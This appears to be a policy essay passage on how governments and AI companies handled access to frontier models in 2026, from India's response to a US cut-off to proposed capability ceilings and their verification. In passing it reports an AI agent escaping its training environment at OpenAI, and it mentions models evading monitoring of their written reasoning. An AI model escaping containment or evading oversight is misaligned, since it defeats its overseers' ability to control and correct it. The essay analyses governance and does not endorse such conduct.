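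Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June, five days after the directive. In the official text, published by PMIndia, he argues that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that access to frontier models should therefore be "broad and inclusive". In the next sentence he asks for that access on behalf of "democratic nations". That criterion would admit India but exclude China and many poorer countries whose insecurity, by his own argument, endangers everyone. He also proposed common standards for testing and releasing AI and said its benefits should reach the whole Global South, but he specifically wanted India to be among the countries with access.

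French President Emmanuel Macron similarly asked for wider access to Mythos so that Europe could defend its power, water and health networks. The summit compromised on access for "trusted partners" on terms acceptable to Washington. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* described this as sorting America's allies into layers.

Some Indian commentators would have accepted a tiered system. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer quoted by Gupta, said India should ask for "allied-tier treatment" or at least a transparent scheme for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI consultancy, wanted published tiers of eligibility because case-by-case approval would turn access into a bargaining tool. Both wanted something like the chip rule that Washington had withdrawn, but with India in a higher tier.

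Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian technology analyst, made a clearer demand for a say in the rules. In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026), he complained that poorer countries encounter frontier AI as users and markets, have little part in deciding what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable, and get less warning than the countries that test the models first. He proposed a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" that would bargain collectively for early warning, shared intelligence and help with testing. His complaint resembles Wang Bingnan's question in Warsaw in 1963 about how a few powers could decide matters that concerned everyone. Nugraha's remedy is milder than China's was, since he wants influence over how others' models spread and does not claim a right to equally powerful ones.

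India's third response was to rely more on itself. Krishnan said the country could not wait for access and his ministry was checking critical code with other models, which he estimated were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. Officials also argued for faster work on Indian frontier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described a proposed fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and calls to use open-source and Chinese models.

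The cut-off strengthened this programme, which had already begun. In February, two months before Mythos became publicly known, India agreed with the United Arab Emirates to build a national AI supercomputer, according to another essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Cerebras, an American chip company, is one of the partners. A supercomputer in India would make it harder for Washington to suddenly cut off access to a model, but India would still need American permission for some of the hardware.

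### The nuclear comparison

Modi did not mention nuclear weapons at Évian. He cited civil aviation and shipping as fields where common rules benefit everyone. In their reported remarks, Sitharaman and Krishnan did not make the nuclear comparison either. Commentators did, and they drew quite different lessons from it.

Arun, a former editor at the *Economic Times*, wrote on 29 April, six weeks before Washington cut off any foreign access, that Mythos could give the United States a position like the one it held between the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. He thought that a small island state could reasonably settle for regulation and fair access, but that India, "an aspiring large power", needed its own models. He argued that the state should build them, as Nehru's government had built the atomic programme, and he named Homi Bhabha, who founded that programme,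 among the leaders to imitate. He wanted India not to need anyone's permission, and he hardly complained about unequal rules.

Chaudhuri, of the Delhi think tank ORF, took the India–United States nuclear agreement of 2005–08 as his precedent. He thought it showed how hard a country that is not an American ally must work to get protected technology, and that it takes pressure from the White House to succeed. In May, when Anthropic's own restrictions were the main obstacle, he proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" between the two countries, in which India would give assurances in return for access. India won its exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules in 2008 with the same approach, and the corridor, like that exemption, would do nothing for other excluded countries.

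The comparison closest to the monopoly charge appeared in Pakistan. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, Ahmad (2026) recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology, and the Symington and Pressler amendments, American laws that later cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme. Ahmad argues that Washington only ever leased out its expertise and kept "the right of eviction", which fairly describes what happened in June 2026. But the sanctions on Pakistan were a response to its nuclear ambitions, as Ahmad acknowledges. The foreigners who lost Fable 5 had done nothing comparable, so the AI cut-off is harder to defend than the sanctions.

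Arun's comparison with 1945 has a different weakness. A bank with access to Mythos for a week can find and fix its own security flaws, whereas a country that borrowed a bomb for a week would be no safer from nuclear attack. Being left out therefore does direct harm, and sharing is more useful than it ever was with nuclear weapons. The American lead was also likely to be shorter than it had been in nuclear weapons. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and tests by Britain's AI Security Institute had already suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable at cyber tasks.

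The June order was more like the export rules that had kept foreign uranium from Indian reactors than like either test ban. India had no agreement to reject. Nobody had asked it to renounce frontier AI or accept inspections, so it had made no concession for which the United States owed it anything.

### When exclusion would matter most

According to Winter-Levy and the other Carnegie authors, how much a country loses by being excluded depends on how fast the best models are improving and on the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

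If the gap is small, an excluded government can use a free model and lose little. If the gap is large but progress is slow, it at least has time to negotiate or catch up. Exclusion hurts most when progress is fast and the gap is wide, because attackers with the newest models would then face defenders whose tools fall further behind every month. The Carnegie authors call this "Chokepoint World". They think it could arise if several conditions held together:

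- Large amounts of computing power keep producing big improvements.
- Companies learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.
- The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls.

Washington would then have the motive and the means to restrict the best models. According to the paper, allied governments might lobby for tiered access, while the public would get much less.

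The evidence from 2026 suggests the gap was real but not yet that wide. Pradhan cites two security firms that used cheaper public models to produce findings similar to those of Mythos, though less accurately. Chaudhuri put comparable Chinese models seven to eighteen months behind. With gaps of that size, losing Fable 5 for eighteen days was a nuisance for most users and a warning to their governments. Losing access to each new model for a year would be far more serious, particularly for a country whose enemies could use those models.

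Governments have responded to the warning in several ways, but few have considered the full range of possible futures, according to the Carnegie paper. Some are paying for national models, and some analysts want countries to pool their money for joint ones. Other governments are trying to adopt AI faster or betting on new technical approaches. Many have done nothing serious. The European Union is supporting large computing centres, but these will still need chips from American companies or Taiwanese factories.

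The paper favours finding a position in the supply chain that others cannot do without, arguing that such leverage helps in almost any future and most in Chokepoint World. India's strongest leverage may be its market. Gupta cites industry estimates that India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, and Chaudhuri warned that India could make it harder for American firms to enter if it were shut out. But that threat works on companies, and the June order came from a government that was prepared to let Anthropic lose customers everywhere, including in the United States.

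China has offered the excluded countries an alternative. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. Ahmad reports the offer at some length, but it is of limited use to India because the two countries share a long and heavily armed border. Chaudhuri thought it would be close to reckless for India to let closed Chinese models search its critical systems for flaws, and he saw little choice but to use American ones until India's own were good enough.

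## AI limits agreed among a few governments or companies

The June order restricted who could use American models but did not limit how capable the models could become. Later in 2026, the governments and companies that lead in frontier AI began discussing such limits among themselves. They agreed to talk about risks and to open a channel for incidents, but they have not adopted a common limit on capability.

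### Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together for the common welfare. China is now one of the few leading powers in AI, but in 1963 one of its ambassadors asked how a few nuclear powers could decide the fate of humanity among themselves.

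At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

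American officials soon played down the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

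Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Washington was still trying to hold back its negotiating partner in 2026, whereas in the 1960s it had worked with Moscow to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

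The monopoly charge doesn't fit these arrangements well, because they impose no obligations on other countries. If Washington and Beijing warn each other about an accident, India loses nothing and is probably safer. Outsiders can still object that nobody consulted them. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

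### What the companies have promised and proposed

American companies already accept some outside checks, but the commitments described here don't limit how capable a model may be. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that provide for evaluating models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety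 Promises*.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a limit on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, they give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that came next. Better predictions mean a lower score. The measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

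*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Pachocki proposes "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of monitoring models, which relies on reading their written reasoning.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate protections before passing each one. They argue that rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much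 smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its training environment.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian writer Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a company would face a real limit if it had to prove its protections before each step. But he would be close to right if the companies judged the proof themselves.

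Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's pretraining scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity had three drawbacks as a limit. The most serious is that it misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic's internal capability index rates them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but a lower index rating, 137 compared with 149. A limit on pretraining would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

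Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to the limit. They could easily make the pretraining score look worse without weakening the model. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

A limit on perplexity alone would repeat the main defect of the 1963 test ban, which allowed underground testing, because developers could still improve their models through reinforcement learning. Pachocki also proposed using "other measurements", and Kaplan wants these to include overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

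The companies' scores are not directly comparable either, because each company cuts text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 120 units. If one company cuts the passage into 150 fragments and the other cuts it into 200, their average errors per fragment are 0.80 and 0.60. A common limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company, though the models are equally good. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a naive limit first. Anthropic therefore has an interest in criticizing the measure.

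Dividing the total error by the number of letters would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to test their models on the same text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks scores are useful even if they can only be compared among one company's models. He also supports Kaplan on the main point, since OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

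In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had made a more definite proposal for enforcement, an industry-funded standards body to vet frontier models before they reached the American market. It would be based on FINRA, the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. A foreign developer might have to submit its model to a body funded by its competitors and answerable to the US government.

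### The wider forums

In the same month governments met in two forums that were open to more countries. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The General Assembly had decided in August 2025 to create it, along with a scientific panel. The secretary-general, António Guterres, told the meeting that every nation needed a seat at the table. On 17 July Xi presented his new cooperation organization in Shanghai and appealed to poorer countries.

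*The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026), from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, compares these forums with the Hassabis proposal and with Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, computing power and minerals that admits countries according to their political alignment. Schoemaker thinks the American arrangements make access depend on accepting terms set in Washington. He argues that China uses the language of inclusion but also wants countries to endorse its approach, and that only the United Nations model would be accountable to all states. He objects most to the idea that a country with limited means can only choose a bloc, since he thinks the rules are still open to change.

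A seat in Geneva is less useful to a government that cannot test a model or buy computing power. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that inclusion depends more on "capability provision" than on seats. By their figures, all of Africa has about 260 data centres, less than six per cent of the American total. They expect poorer countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as affordable computing and data in local languages, rather than form a united third bloc, because India or Brazil can do things that a Pacific island cannot. Their argument suits China's diplomacy, but it also sensibly corrects the idea that giving every country a vote would settle the complaint.

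### Two governments, five companies

Suppose the United States, China, three American companies and two Chinese companies agree not to build any model above level 100 on a shared capability index. The strongest members reach that level on 1 January 2027 and stop there.

Governments and companies left out of an agreement to limit AI could object to it. An Indian minister could say that two countries had waited until their own companies were ahead before writing a rule for a technology everyone depends on. A European developer could say that five competitors had agreed to stop competing. Small countries with no plans for frontier AI might welcome the limits, as many welcomed the 1963 test ban for reducing radioactive fallout.

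Outsiders could also catch up. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by five to twelve months. If outsiders building on open models kept that pace, they would reach level 100 between June 2027 and January 2028. They might take longer, because they train on answers from the leaders' models, which would have stopped improving. If the two Chinese members had been publishing open models, they would also have to stop at the ceiling, but nobody could recall the models already downloaded.

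Computing power might be less of an obstacle than it appears. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A country with 50,000 advanced chips, about the quota that the abandoned American rule of 2025 would have given India, could perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second if each chip sustained 400 trillion. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take five million seconds, or 58 days. With home-made chips a quarter as fast, the same run would take nearly eight months.

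This calculation understates how much computing an outsider would need, because a company runs many experiments before the final training run and a less skilled team needs more computing to get the same result. Bessent thinks that even China's own chips are "probably many years behind", though he was defending the export controls at the time. Few countries could reach the ceiling alone within a year, but several could do it within a few years, especially if they pooled their chips.

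The members would then have to decide what to do about a country approaching level 100. They could let it catch up and invite it to accept the same limit. If they instead used their control of chips to keep it at level 80, the agreement would become a monopoly, whatever its original purpose, because five companies would be selling something nobody else could build.

Commercial interest would push the members towards the second choice. A ceiling that binds only its members hurts the leaders' business, because competitors can catch up while the leaders stand still. The companies would therefore have good reason to ask Washington and Beijing to slow everyone else down. They could describe this as a safety measure, and it might be one, since a model above the ceiling would be as dangerous in an outsider's hands as in a member's.

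### How a ceiling differs from the nuclear treaties

A capability ceiling would restrain the most advanced AI developers first, whereas the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from improving their weapons. The nearest precedent is V. C. Trivedi's 1967 proposal that every country stop producing nuclear weapons. If AI leaders accepted a ceiling, they would be making a concession that India sought from the nuclear powers but never got.

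A ceiling on AI capability would be harder to define and verify than a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test of any significant size from another continent, and governments largely agree on what an explosion is. A model's measured capability depends on who tests it and how, and a company can keep a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's new charts included three unreleased models, and the one from November scored well above the company's best public model. A ceiling that covered only released models would let members keep improving their private ones and using them for research.

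Companies are also unusual parties to an arms control agreement. A government remains bound when its leaders change, but a company can be sold, go bankrupt or lose its best researchers to a new firm that has not signed the agreement. Competition authorities normally forbid rivals from agreeing to limit the quality of their products, so the companies would probably need government permission. Nuclear arsenals cost the countries that own them money, whereas a model just below the agreed limit could earn its owner billions of dollars a year.

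AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. China took almost ten years to get from Mao's decision to build a bomb to its first test. If open models trail the leading ones by a year or less, those who object to being excluded could have a rival programme soon after the agreement is made.

### Five choices in the design

The members would first have to decide how others could join. A capability criterion would be fairer than a cut-off date like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, because any developer that met it could join with the same duties and vote. The criterion would still have to measure the right thing. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but according to McCandlish, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have fallen below that threshold. Members could also keep outsiders from joining by raising the criterion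 whenever one came close to meeting it.

The members' own duties would need few exceptions and firm dates, which Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks. An AI agreement could cover both stages of training and every internal model from the first day. It would also need a rule for raising the limit. If the seven members could raise it on their own whenever they felt ready, outsiders would suspect them of setting it to suit their product plans.

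Inspection of members, which the nuclear-weapon states avoided, would be the hardest of the five to arrange. AI companies have started to admit outsiders, but on their own terms. The research group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, and it would be greater if the inspectors came from a rival government.

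Tran argues that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India could act as brokers between the United States and China by certifying AI systems, since neither power can credibly verify the other's. This would give some outsiders a real part in the agreement. They would need the skill to recognize cheating, and both governments would have to trust them with secrets. Brazil and Argentina solved a similar problem by inspecting each other, but they had much less to hide and no foreign competitors to worry about.

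Outsiders would also want something in return for restraint. A ceiling that prevented an AI disaster would benefit every country, whether or not it signed, but members can withhold access to their models. They could promise outsiders reliable use of any model below the ceiling that they sell at home. They would find it hard to argue that a model is safe for an American bank's customers but not for an Indian bank's. Cai and Guan would add help with testing models, buying them on fair terms and getting computing power, plus contracts that do not tie a country to one supplier. Some of this help would bring outsiders closer to the ceiling, so a member that wanted to keep its lead would resist it.

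The last choice is how the agreement should end or change. An AI ceiling could lapse every year or two unless the members renewed it, with excluded governments invited to the review. The expiry date would give those governments leverage. Companies would understandably want the right to leave if an outsider passed the ceiling, but this would let one reckless developer end the agreement, much as any of the 44 listed states can block the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty from taking effect. Members could instead agree to meet within weeks and decide together whether to raise the limit, tolerate the outsider or put pressure on it.

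### Whether to start with a few

The best argument for starting with a few governments or companies is speed. In July 1963 three governments finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days of talks, after years of failure in a larger forum. The negotiations for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty took more than two and a half years. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities if pretraining continues to improve at its recent pace, and he doesn't know what they will be. If he is right, waiting for every government to agree could leave no limit in place when one is needed.

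A small group can also cover most of the immediate danger, because only a few companies build the most capable models. A rule that included many countries without such companies but left out OpenAI would be more representative but nearly useless. The excluded countries would get some protection without giving up anything, at least at first. Members could test whether the limits and inspections worked before asking others to rely on them.

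The case against starting with a few parties is that the founders write rules they later find hard to give up. The five nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals and their special status. Holdouts also get used to refusing, as India did. A government that had spent billions on its own models because two powers ignored it would not readily accept the limits those powers had set.

But the nuclear holdouts also had other reasons to refuse. China would almost certainly have built the bomb even under a treaty it had helped write, and India might have feared China just as much after a wider negotiation. Inviting everyone to negotiate an AI limit from the start would therefore not guarantee that everyone accepted it, and it would give each government a chance to delay it.

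The two sides disagree more about how long the founders can wait before admitting others than about who should begin. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived for 24 years without France and China, but an AI ceiling probably could not last that long with capable holdouts. If outsiders trail by about a year, the founders would have roughly that long to offer them a vote, inspection rights and dependable access. After that, some outsiders could ignore the ceiling, and the founders would have to bargain with them or try to cut off their chip supply.
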